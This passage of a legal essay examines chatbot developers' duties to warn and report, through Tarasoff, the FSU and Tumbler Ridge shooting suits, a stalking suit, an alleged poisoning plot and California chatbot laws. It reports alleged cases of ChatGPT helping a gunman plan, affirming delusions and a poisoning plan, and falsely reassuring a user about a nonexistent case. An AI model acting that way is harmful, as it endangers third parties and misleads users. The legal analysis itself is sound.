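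The leading case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 a student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, when she came home from abroad. The campus police detained him at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and he killed her two months later. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That might mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step.

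This duty differs from the one in the boat case in almost every way. It arises from the therapist's relationship with the patient, not from a defective product. The warning goes to someone other than the user. The duty requires knowledge of one person's intentions, whereas AMF only had to know how its boats behaved. The heeding presumption doesn't obviously apply, because it concerns users of products. Without it, a plaintiff would have to prove what the victim or the police would have done if warned.

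Courts and legislatures have kept the duty narrow. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighborhood, and within a day he did. The California Supreme Court held that the county did not have to warn the neighborhood, because he had not threatened an identifiable child. A later California statute limits a therapist's duty to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to adopt *Tarasoff* at all, partly because psychiatrists are not very good at predicting violence.

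A chat company is not a therapist, and the law usually doesn't require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's crime. In California, a plaintiff can overcome that rule by showing a special relationship or by showing that the defendant helped create the danger. The second argument is more promising against a developer, because a model that encouraged an attacker or improved his plan did more than receive his messages. The *Garcia* court took much the same approach under Florida law. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) lists among the core unsettled issues whether chatbot providers must identify likely misuse and users with improper motives.

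A broad duty to report would also catch many innocent people. ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. Suppose that 80 of them are planning an attack, and that a detector catches 90 percent of those but also flags one innocent user in 100,000. It would flag 72 attackers and about 8,000 people who were writing thrillers, venting or asking about the news, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. Human reviewers can remove many of the mistakes, but not all of them, and a visit from the police can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. These errors are a good reason not to require a report on every flag, but a much weaker excuse for not reporting when a company's own reviewers have read a conversation and concluded that the threat is real.

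According to Rinkerman, OpenAI introduced a feature in May 2026 that lets adults nominate a trusted contact, whom the company may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers indicate that the user has seriously discussed self-harm. The user agrees to this in advance, which someone planning a murder would not do. Still, the feature makes it hard to argue that a chat company has no practical way to notice danger and tell someone.

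### The Florida State University suits

A gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was one of the two killed, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman in federal court in Florida in May 2026. Her claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, according to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*.

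The complaint in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) alleges that the accused gunman talked with ChatGPT for months, that ChatGPT identified his guns from photographs and explained how to use them, and that he was still consulting it about a shotgun shortly before he opened fire. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that state authorities have separately disclosed that ChatGPT gave him information about when and where on campus he would find the most people. OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

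Joshi accuses OpenAI of failing to build a product that would refuse to take part in such conversations, failing to build one that would alert a person that the police might need to investigate, and failing to warn the public of dangers it had identified while developing ChatGPT.

Only the third is a failure to warn in the sense of the boat case, and it looks like the weakest. Sam Pavlides could have bought a different boat. Chabba probably could have done little with a public notice that ChatGPT might help people plan attacks, having not used the product and having no particular reason to stay away from the campus that day. The alleged failure to alert anyone is closer to *Tarasoff*, although the complaint describes a danger to whoever happened to be at the student union. *Thompson* and *Boynton* would also both be obstacles if a Florida court found them persuasive. The alleged failure to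 refuse is a design claim.

One allegation in the complaint could cause trouble for all three. The gunman allegedly followed ChatGPT's advice on the shotgun, but it failed to fire and he went back to his car for a handgun. Joshi may have to show that ChatGPT's help with the handgun or the timing mattered, since its most immediate advice apparently led to a weapon that did not work.

OpenAI moved to dismiss one of the Florida suits in September 2026. According to Law360's summary, the company argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plan and owed nobody a warning that might have stopped him. The argument about knowledge is strong if nobody at the company read the conversations. Joshi alleges that, taken together, they would have led "any thinking human" to expect an imminent attack. If that is true, the court still has to decide whether the company should have had a person or a better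 program reviewing them, a question of reasonable care that courts often leave to a jury. The argument that OpenAI owed no warning is probably right about product warnings, for the reasons that defeated the fertilizer plaintiffs, but less clearly right about a duty to alert the police.

Joshi has since told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Other plaintiffs have sued over the same shooting. Cross (2026), in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*, reports that a survivor, Reese Gourley, has sued. Elizabeth Mall and Madison Askins have filed complaints against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the same federal court. The court does not appear to have ruled on OpenAI's motion as of early December.

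Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in state court in June 2026. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that the state accuses them of failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous, marketing it as safe even for children, and aiding and abetting mass shooters. In a statement on the suit, the Florida Attorney General's Office relied on the state's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices. That gives the state an easier path than Joshi has, because a deceptive-practices claim generally depends on whether the marketing would have misled reasonable consumers. Florida therefore may not need to prove that a warning would have stopped any particular gunman. The state has also asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

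### The Tumbler Ridge suits

The suits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, rely much less on product warnings. The victims and their families allege that OpenAI was negligent because it did not tell the police about the shooter's conversations. The number of claims reached 37 in September 2026, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation. The province is now also suing.

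These plaintiffs have better evidence of knowledge than Joshi does. OpenAI has said that it banned the shooter's account in June 2025, about eight months before the attack, and that she opened another and kept using ChatGPT. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). His apology is not a legal admission that OpenAI had a duty to call the police, but it will be difficult for the company to say it had no idea there was anything to report.

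To prove causation, the plaintiffs will have to show what the police would have done with a report in June 2025 and why that would have prevented a shooting eight months later, in February 2026. The police might have searched the home, taken away weapons or arranged treatment, or they might have had one conversation and closed the file. In *Tarasoff*, the campus police detained the student and then let him go. A presumption that product users follow warnings would not help establish how officials would have responded to a report.

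Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI filed dozens of motions in September arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. The company says the suits raise questions about the province's policing, mental health treatment, firearms rules and schools. If the judge agrees, the American court will dismiss the cases without deciding whether OpenAI owed a duty, leaving that question to a Canadian court, under its own law.

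In the one recent ruling, on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT be released on December 8, except for those about weapons and explosives. The parties must discuss how to file those under seal. She wrote that a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health. That suggests the litigation may be as much about ChatGPT's responses as about the call that OpenAI did not make.

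Corley also rejected OpenAI's argument that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy statute, required the logs to stay sealed, because the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. A chat company might cite the same Act to explain why it couldn't report a user. That defense would be weak even if the Act applied. The Act allows a provider to disclose messages to the authorities when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, though it does not require the provider to do so.

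### The stalking suit and the alleged murder plot

*Tarasoff* is hard to apply to the mass shootings because the attackers may not have named anyone. In two other suits against OpenAI, the company might have been able to identify the victim.

In one, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of a man who was stalking her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her allegation that OpenAI had at one point deactivated his account after flagging it for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons." She says the company knew he was dangerous but failed to warn anyone named in his chats or suspend his access. If she can prove this, her case has most of what the therapist's duty requires: a specific danger, an identifiable victim and a company that had noticed the user. But OpenAI was not the man's therapist. The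 flag may also have had little to do with her, since an interest in weapons of mass destruction doesn't show that a man is a threat to a particular woman.

James Gates, of North Carolina, sued OpenAI and Altman in a San Francisco court on November 5, 2026. He alleges ChatGPT fed his wife's delusions about him as their marriage broke down and then helped her plan to poison him, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*. The complaint says he fell violently ill and months later found a handwritten note listing substances and doses, with a reminder to clear her conversations and log out of ChatGPT. It also says she asked the chatbot about a poisonous plant and whether an autopsy would detect it, presenting the questions as a way to protect herself from her husband. The chatbot allegedly replied that she was asking "for exactly the right reason."

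None of this has been tested in court. Prosecutors charged Gates's wife with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. Gates faces a lower standard of proof in his civil case, where he needs to show only that his account is more likely true than not. But he will have to prove there was a plot before he can blame OpenAI for helping with it. OpenAI says it banned the user and gave the police information for their investigation.

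Hindustan Times' *'She didn't act alone'* (2026) reports that the suit has nine causes of action. Warning Gates's wife about what ChatGPT could do would have been useless if she was planning a murder, as the complaint alleges. A warning might have helped earlier, if she was becoming delusional and did not realize that the chatbot tended to agree with her. Warning Gates himself seems more natural, and he would have been easy to find because he was married to the user. But a reviewer who took her alleged questions at face value would have seen a frightened woman who thought her husband might poison her, and might have concluded that she was the one who needed protection.

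## What an adequate warning would say, and to whom

AMF could have written an adequate warning on one page of its manual. The developer of a general-purpose model has a harder job because the model poses many unrelated dangers, some of them to people who will never use it. Under the test in *Pavlides*, a warning must still catch the user's attention, give a fair indication of the specific risks and be as forceful as the danger warrants.

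### The notices that chat services show

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have each displayed a short notice near the text box that the system can make mistakes and that users should double-check its answers. The notice is easy to overlook because it is small and always there. It is also no stronger when the danger is greater, since a user who asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller sees the same notice as one who asks for a limerick.

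The bigger weakness of "can make mistakes," the line under a chat window, is that it doesn't mention any kind of harm. The label in *Borel* at least showed insulation workers which substance to avoid and that the harm came from breathing it, but the Fifth Circuit still found "may be harmful" too general.

In 2023 the notice was slightly more specific: "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." The software developer Simon Willison called it "clearly inadequate." His example was a reply in which ChatGPT apologized, claimed to have double-checked a court case that did not exist, and told the user to look for it in two legal databases that ChatGPT could not access. A user who knows that chatbots make mistakes might ask the chatbot whether it is sure, and the false reassurance removes the doubt that would have led them to check elsewhere. Newer models can search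 the web, so this failure is probably rarer, but a notice that only advises checking still doesn't tell users that the chatbot may be the wrong place to check.

The companies' legal documents are more informative. Anthropic's terms for Claude, as archived by ConductAtlas (2026), caution that answers can be seriously wrong "even if they appear accurate because of their level of detail or specificity." This is a proper warning because it identifies the feature that misleads people. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use* (2026), OpenAI makes users responsible for evaluating an answer before they rely on it. OpenAI's privacy policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *ChatGPT Factual Accuracy Disclaimer* (2026), best explains why answers go wrong. It says that ChatGPT predicts the words "most likely to appear next," which may not be the most accurate ones. But hardly anyone worried about a drug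 dose would look in a privacy policy, so these passages don't meet the requirement that a warning catch the user's attention.

Microsoft's terms for Copilot, last updated in October 2025 according to TechDaily's *AI Companies Warn Users Not to Rely on AI Outputs*, are much blunter. They describe Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and tell users not to rely on it for important advice. But Microsoft also sells versions of Copilot to businesses as a work tool, so readers have little reason to take this literally. The disclaimer is close to the kind of warning that worried the California Supreme Court in *Anderson*, one so broad that it is practically useless.

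A usage policy sets out what users may do with a product but doesn't explain how the product could hurt them. Users will also reasonably discount a rule that the product doesn't follow. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) describes how OpenAI reworded its rules on legal and medical advice in October 2025. Some lawyers celebrated what they took to be a ban on legal advice, but ChatGPT kept drafting contracts for anyone who asked.

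A message inside the answer is more likely to catch the user's attention. Reis et al. (2026) found that when asked medical questions, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and GPT-4o gave explicit or urgent referrals to care in 88 or 89 percent of their replies, compared with 74 percent for DeepSeek-V3. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that medical disclaimers became rarer in models released between 2022 and 2025. These findings don't necessarily conflict. A model could easily get better at telling users when their condition calls for a doctor while dropping disclaimers about its own fitness to give medical advice.

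### A warning about drug doses and a warning for someone in crisis

If courts adopted Henderson and Twerski's proposal, a plaintiff would have to put forward the warning that the developer should have given. For a mistaken user who asks about combining two drugs, it might read:

> This chatbot sometimes gives a wrong dose or misses a dangerous drug interaction. A wrong answer can look as detailed and certain as a right one, and asking it to check again may not catch the error. Ask a pharmacist before you take anything. If someone who has taken drugs is breathing slowly or won't wake up, call 911 now.

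The service could show this warning above the answer, and only when the question is about drugs, which AMF could not have done with a printed manual. The text describes the error, explains why the reader might miss it and gives an alternative. Its last sentence is roughly as forceful as the danger requires.

The warning is less clear about the extent of the risk, which the Fifth Circuit also expects a warning to disclose. "Sometimes" could mean one answer in 20 or one in 5,000, and a sensible person might treat those very differently. A developer that has tested its model on drug questions could state the actual rate, although it might change with every update.

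Warning about dangers other than drug doses is harder. Somebody hurt by bad advice about wiring will point out that the service had no notice about wiring. If the developer writes a notice for every danger it can think of, users will see so many that they stop reading them. Showing each notice only when it is relevant helps, but the software has to recognize the topic. It might not show the drug notice to a teenager who asks whether a friend who "took some stuff" will be okay.

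For a distressed user, the warning might read:

> This chatbot tends to agree with people, and it may go along with ideas that are false or dangerous to you. Its safety features can become less reliable in long conversations. If you have been feeling hopeless, or certain of something that everyone around you doubts, tell someone you trust what you have been discussing here. In the US you can call or text 988 at any hour.

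This warning describes what the product does, which a crisis line number alone does not. OpenAI would have trouble arguing that it could not have known either fact, because it had already withdrawn one update for being too agreeable, and in August 2025 it acknowledged the problem with long conversations.

It is hard to decide when to show the warning. Most people are well when they sign up and may think it concerns somebody else, although they are also best able to plan then, as Sam Pavlides could have done on land. Somebody in a crisis may no longer be able to use the warning. A man who believes that ChatGPT has uncovered a plot against him could easily take the notice as part of the plot. He could also ask the chatbot whether the notice is true, and if its answers tend to agree with him, they may reassure him that his case is different. The product's own output would then contradict the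 warning, as the salesman in the boat case contradicted what a good manual would have contained.

### The notices that California requires

California already requires some warnings by law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) think this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises businesses that use somebody else's chatbot to revisit their contracts, because the statute can treat them as operators too.

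An operator has to give up to four kinds of notice:

- If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, it must tell users that it is not.
- If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, it must refer them to a crisis service.
- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, at least every three hours, remind the user of this and suggest a break.
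- It must disclose to all users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors."

Under an earlier draft, everyone would have received the AI reminder at the start of each conversation and every three hours after that, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

Most of these would fail the test in *Pavlides* if they were a developer's only warning. The notice about suitability is hardly better than "may be harmful," since it leaves parents to guess which minors are at risk and of what. The reminder that a chatbot is AI addresses a real confusion, because Megan Garcia alleged that her son believed the characters were real. But a user can know that he is talking to software and still believe its claims about his medication or his family.

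An operator that gives all the notices can still lose a failure-to-warn claim, because SB 243 expressly leaves its other legal duties in place. AMF was in a similar position, with a boat that met every government and industry standard. If an operator doesn't give the notices, an injured person can sue separately under the statute and recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

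The legislature has since written stricter rules for children. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, named for Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026, and that OpenAI supported it. The law requires disclosures "reasonably calculated to be noticed and understood by a child" (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026), which is close to the *Pavlides* standard for attention and clarity. By 2028, operators that allow children must also test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features.

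Most of these duties start in July 2027. The new law also deletes SB 243's notices for known minors, apparently from January 2027, which would leave about six months in which neither set applies.

Adam's Law directs some warnings to parents. If an operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher calls this a duty to alert parents, which slightly overstates it, because the operator may choose the crisis line. The operator must also notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot.

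Parents are probably the best audience for a warning about distressed minors. They want to keep the child safe, they aren't in crisis, and they can take away the phone. A warning months before a crisis would do more than an alert during it. It should explain that children can become attached to a chatbot and that the chatbot may agree with dangerous ideas. Warning parents won't help every child, since some are in danger from their parents. For that reason, the statute doesn't require an alert that could put the child at risk of serious harm.

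### A precise warning about uplift

Requiring a warning to name specific risks works against its purpose when the user is malicious. A notice that a model can help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon would describe the danger fairly well, but it would also advertise the model to people who want to make one.

A notice could do harm by giving would-be attackers the idea of using the model. Suppose, using the invented figures from the fertilizer discussion, that 260 people want to carry out a catastrophic attack, and that each has a 2 percent chance of succeeding with textbooks and a 5 percent chance with the model. If 26 of them think of using the model and the rest rely on textbooks, about 6 attacks succeed on average. If a notice gives another 52 the idea and discourages nobody, the average rises to about 7.5.

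The counterargument is that Anthropic already publishes this information in its system cards, and anyone prepared to spend months on a weapon has probably tried a chatbot. In that case, a general notice does almost no harm and no good. The danger grows as the notice becomes more precise. A warning that listed the steps on which the model helps most, or the kinds of request that get past its filters, would be close to a set of instructions. Courts, which normally push makers toward more detailed warnings, would have to push for less detail here.

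A notice that the company reviews flagged conversations and may call the police could deter some attackers, because it describes a risk to them. But it is really a threat, and an attacker can avoid that risk by downloading an open-weight model.

A better response is to warn someone besides the user. Under the commentary to the 1998 Restatement, a maker may have to warn people other than buyers and users if a reasonable seller would know that they can reduce or avoid the risk. This could include deployers and governments, but it rules out most potential victims of an attack, who are usually impossible to identify and could do little with the information.

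### Deployers

American law has two rules about warnings for products that experts use or prescribe. Under the sophisticated-user rule, a maker doesn't have to warn trained users about dangers they know or should know. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court applied this rule to an air-conditioning technician who said he had inhaled toxic gas from heated refrigerant. Under the learned-intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug generally satisfies its duty by warning the doctor, who knows the patient and decides whether to prescribe.

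The sophisticated-user rule gives developers only partial protection. A hospital's software engineers surely know that language models can invent facts, but they can't be expected to know that a new model does unusually badly on children's doses if only the developer has tested it for that.

Whether a deployer resembles a doctor depends on what it does with the answers. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a nurse at a Texas clinic gave a baby a polio vaccine, and the baby developed polio. Wyeth had put a warning in the package, but nobody passed it on to the parents. The court held that Wyeth could not rely on the rule that a drug maker need only warn the doctor, because no doctor had made an individual decision about the child. An AI tool that drafts answers for a physician to review is like a prescription drug. A pharmacy chain's chatbot that answers customers directly is like the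 vaccine given at the clinic, so its developer would be safer making sure the warning reaches the customer.

Courts also disagree about what the maker owes when a business stands between it and the person at risk. In an argument before the Texas Supreme Court, recorded by Texas Courts, a lawyer said that some courts hold that the maker owes the worker a warning but can meet that duty by warning an employer who can be expected to pass it on. Others, the lawyer said, hold that the maker owes a warning only to the employer. A developer would much prefer the second rule, because its responsibility would end once it had warned the deployer. Under the first, it would have to show that it was reasonable to rely on that particular deployer, which would be difficult if it sells access to anyone with a credit card.

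Many deployers also change the product by giving the model a persona, connecting it to their own data or training it further. The leading case on products finished by someone else is *Verge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1978), about a garbage truck with no reversing alarm. Ford built the cab and chassis, and another company added the compactor. The Third Circuit held that responsibility for a missing safety device depends on trade custom, the companies' relative expertise and practicality. It concluded that the company that added the compactor should have fitted the alarm.

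In *GMC v. Saenz on Behalf of Saenz* (1994), the Texas Supreme Court considered how the rule applies to warnings. General Motors built a bare truck in 1972. Fifteen years later, a paving contractor added a 2,000-gallon water tank, which made the truck far too heavy when full. A tire blew out on the highway and two workers died. GM won on causation because nobody had paid attention to its warnings. But GM accepted that it had a duty to warn about overloading in general, and the court confirmed that the original manufacturer must warn about known and foreseeable dangers of what it made, but not about dangers specific to a later change that it could not foresee.

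This is a fairly sensible way to divide responsibility for warnings between AI developers and deployers. The developer knows how the model behaves, so it should tell deployers that the model can state wrong doses confidently, that it tends to agree with users, and that further training can weaken its safeguards. The deployer knows its customers and controls what they see, so a pharmacy should tell its customers that its assistant can't access prescriptions they filled elsewhere.

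The line is less clear when the deployer's change is predictable. GM designed its truck so that buyers could adapt it to many uses, and developers likewise sell models for others to build on. A developer may not foresee a particular app, but by now it can foresee that someone will turn its model into a romantic companion or an amateur therapist.

### System cards as warnings

A system card often contains the specific information that the line under the chat window lacks. *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) describes such documents as "filed where a regulator might someday look." Researchers, journalists and some business customers read them too, so that description is a little unfair. But a system card fails as a warning to consumers because no one hands it to them when they open a chat app, the way the dealer's salesman handed Sam Pavlides the manual.

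A model card works better as a warning to deployers, who have technical staff and a choice of models. But the card has to describe the model they are using, and a deployer that trains the model further may no longer be using the one it describes.

A card's conclusion may also weaken its warning about weapons. After reporting its finding about Mythos Preview and weapons, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk to be very low with safeguards on. That judgment may well be accurate, but a deployer or an official who reads it could reasonably conclude that they don't need to do anything in particular.

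### Telling a government and withholding the details

The best recent example of a warning that reached people who could act on it concerns cryptography. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On December 2, the National Security Agency had announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026).

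The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and restricted access to the findings. They still advised the public to move quickly to newer encryption standards that don't share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes in detail an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details gave attackers little.

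The approach in December had a drawback. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. People who hear of a serious weakness but aren't told what it is have to guess how worried to be.

The cryptography warning was possible because the remedy could be described without describing the attack. Members of the public have no equivalent of a software update against biological uplift, but a government that learns which steps a model makes easier could stockpile treatments or tighten checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA. The cryptographic weaknesses also existed before anyone built a model able to find them, so they were not defects in the models. The cryptography warning is therefore an example of how to warn, not evidence that product liability law required it.

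If a developer warned nobody in government and an attack followed, a victim suing for failure to warn would have to prove what officials would have done if warned. The Tumbler Ridge families face the same difficulty with the police. A developer that warned the government would have some evidence of reasonable care, but no general rule treats officials as the public's learned intermediary.

Warnings to the general public tend to be less useful. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. According to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the letter identified hospitals and water treatment plants as targets and gave organizations only months to prepare. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the signatories expected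 attacks to become more frequent and complicated. A hospital could use the letter to argue for a bigger security budget, but not to decide which systems to fix first, so a court applying *Pavlides* would probably find the warning too general.

### When a warning does not excuse the design

Even a perfect warning may not protect a developer that could have made the model safer. Under comment j of the 1965 Restatement, a product that is safe for those who follow its warning is not defective. The 1998 Restatement rejects that approach. Under its comment l, a maker that can reasonably design out a risk generally has to do so, and cannot rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. The stated reasons are that warnings may not reach users, and that users may be inattentive or "insufficiently motivated to follow the instructions or heed the warnings." The lack of motivation would be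 most extreme in a user planning a murder.

The Texas Supreme Court adopted the new rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a case with an unusually good warning. Roberto Martinez was putting a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim when the tire exploded. A red and yellow label on the tire warned users never to do this and showed a worker flying through the air. Martinez had just taken a 16-inch tire off the same rim, so he thought the sizes matched. His family challenged the tire's design, not the label. They argued that Goodrich should have used a stronger wire in the part of the tire that grips the rim. Competitors had done so for years, they said, and Goodrich itself began doing so in some tires a year after it made this one. The court upheld the compensation award.

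The opinion also quotes an illustration from the Restatement about a worker who slips while jumping onto a moving garbage truck and loses a foot in its machinery. The truck had a warning in large red letters, but a warning can't stop someone from slipping, and a guard might have saved his foot. A distressed user is in much the same position. If a chatbot deepens delusions over hundreds of messages, changing how the model responds may help far more than a better notice at the top of the screen. Adam's Law also takes this approach, setting a default limit of one hour per session for children and requiring reasonable measures against excessive flattery.

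A developer therefore can't answer a design claim by pointing out that its usage policy prohibits weapons work. But the plaintiff has to show that the safer design was feasible and that its benefits would foreseeably have exceeded its costs, including any loss of usefulness. Suppose a service gets 100 million harmless questions a day. A filter that blocks most dangerous requests and wrongly refuses one harmless question in 10,000 would turn away 10,000 of them. A stricter filter that catches slightly more but wrongly refuses one in 50 would turn away 2 million, many of them from students, nurses and researchers. A jury could easily find the first filter reasonable and the second not. (These numbers are also invented.)

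Warnings still count in this comparison. The dissenting justices in *Martinez* pointed out that few accidents had been reported for tires with this label, and the majority agreed that this was relevant but not conclusive. Under comment l, an adequate warning is normally enough when no reasonable redesign would remove a risk. That matters most for mistaken users, because nobody knows how to train a model that never gives a wrong answer. But a developer could have the model look up doses in a checked database, and a plaintiff would ask why the developer relied on a warning instead.

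Open-weight models are the hardest case for this rule, because users can remove many of the safeguards after downloading the model. A plaintiff could propose leaving dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to undo. The plaintiff could also argue that the developer should have kept the weights on its own computers, but the court would then have to decide whether a model that nobody can download is a safer design of the same product or a different product.

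## How the presumption that warnings are heeded works

A plaintiff who has shown that a warning was missing or inadequate must also show that an adequate one would have changed what happened. The Texas Supreme Court explained why this is difficult in *General Motors v. Saenz*, the case about the overloaded water truck. Whether two cars would still have collided if one driver had braked is mostly a matter of physics, but whether somebody would have followed a warning is "more psychology." A few plaintiffs can show that they habitually follow instructions, but many can only say that they would have followed this one, which almost any plaintiff would say. If the user is dead, there may be no evidence at all.

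Even a living plaintiff may not be allowed to testify that she would have heeded a warning. In *Moore v. Ford Motor Co.* (2011), a 300-pound woman sued Ford because her seat had collapsed when another car hit hers from behind. As Hoffman (2017), a critic of the presumption, explains the decision, she had to prove what she would have done if warned, but a judge could exclude her evidence on that point as speculation. The Missouri Supreme Court called this a "Catch-22" and relied on the heeding presumption to avoid it.

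Citing a large body of social science research, the law professors Aaron Twerski and Neil Cohen argue in *Resolving the Dilemma of Nonjusticiable Causation in Failure-to-Warn Litigation* (2010) that, except in extreme cases, injured people can't prove what they would probably have done with a warning. If so, courts that require ordinary proof will reject most failure-to-warn claims, including good ones. If courts instead presume that the person would have heeded a warning, they will compensate some people whom no warning would have saved.

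### From comment j to *Magro*

Under comment j of the 1965 Restatement, a seller who gives a warning may assume that people will heed it. The comment has no rule about what to assume when the seller gave no warning, a question the Texas Supreme Court considered in a case about a barber who hurt his hand.

In July 1966, W. T. Jacobs was adding freon to his car's air conditioner when the can exploded. He had connected it to the high-pressure side of the compressor, which forced pressure into the can until it burst. The label gave general directions and warned only against letting the can get hotter than 125°F. A jury found that the lack of a warning about the high-pressure side had exposed Jacobs to an unreasonable risk, but refused to find that it had caused his injury. An appeals court thought the jury's answer on causation was irrelevant and awarded him $24,000.

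Justice Pope, writing for the Texas Supreme Court in *Technical Chemical Company v. Jacobs* (1972), disagreed and held that Jacobs had to prove causation. But he recognized that such proof might be impossible if the user had died, and he discussed a suggestion that the law could presume the user would have heeded a warning. The reasoning was that comment j's assumption, which helps sellers who warned, should also help users who weren't warned. The manufacturer could rebut the presumption with evidence that the user was blind, illiterate, drunk, irresponsible or "lax in judgment."

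Jacobs was poorly placed to benefit from this presumption. He had first testified that he was standing under a shade tree, about to read the label, when the can exploded. At trial, other witnesses' testimony forced him to concede that he had already connected it. Because he had not read the label he was given, the jury was entitled to conclude that he would have ignored a better one. The court nevertheless sent the case back, because the appeals court had also held that the jury's answer went against the great weight of the evidence.

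Two years later, the Fifth Circuit turned Pope's discussion into a rule in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*, the case about the baby who developed polio after a vaccination. Pope had written that the law would presume Jacobs "would have read" an adequate warning. The Fifth Circuit went further and presumed that a consumer would also have acted on it to minimize the risks. That is a much bigger assumption, since plenty of people read a warning without acting on it.

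There was little evidence about what Anita Reyes's mother would have done if warned. One expert testified that some local pediatricians had begun giving babies a killed-virus vaccine before the live one, so a mother who knew of the danger might have had an alternative. On the other hand, Mrs. Reyes had gone back to the clinic twice for more vaccine, even after Anita had polio, though nobody had told her about the danger by then. The Fifth Circuit thought any testimony from her about what she would have done would be "speculative and self-serving," and used the presumption to supply the missing proof.

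In *Pavlides* (1984), the court applied the presumption from *Reyes* to Sam Pavlides's boat. But *Reyes* applied Texas law, and the Texas Supreme Court later explained that it had discussed the presumption in the freon case without adopting it. It first adopted the presumption in *Magro v. Ragsdale Brothers* (1986), two years after *Pavlides* relied on it as Texas law.

The plaintiff in *Magro* injured his hand while cleaning a machine. A jury found that the lack of instructions had caused the injury, but an appeals court thought the evidence too weak. The Texas Supreme Court used the presumption that warnings are heeded to restore the jury's finding. It held that the plaintiff's inattention on one occasion did not rebut the presumption. He had also testified that he would have heeded a warning, so the finding did not rest on the presumption alone.

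### *General Motors v. Saenz*

Jacobs and Magro had no warning about the danger that hurt them, whereas the truck in *Saenz* had a warning that nobody read. General Motors had attached a metal plate to the driver's doorjamb, at eye level, that listed the truck's maximum safe weight. The plate also said that overloading could void the warranty and referred the reader to the owner's manual, which was in the glove compartment. Page two of the manual, under a heading in large block letters, warned that overloading could create "serious potential safety hazards."

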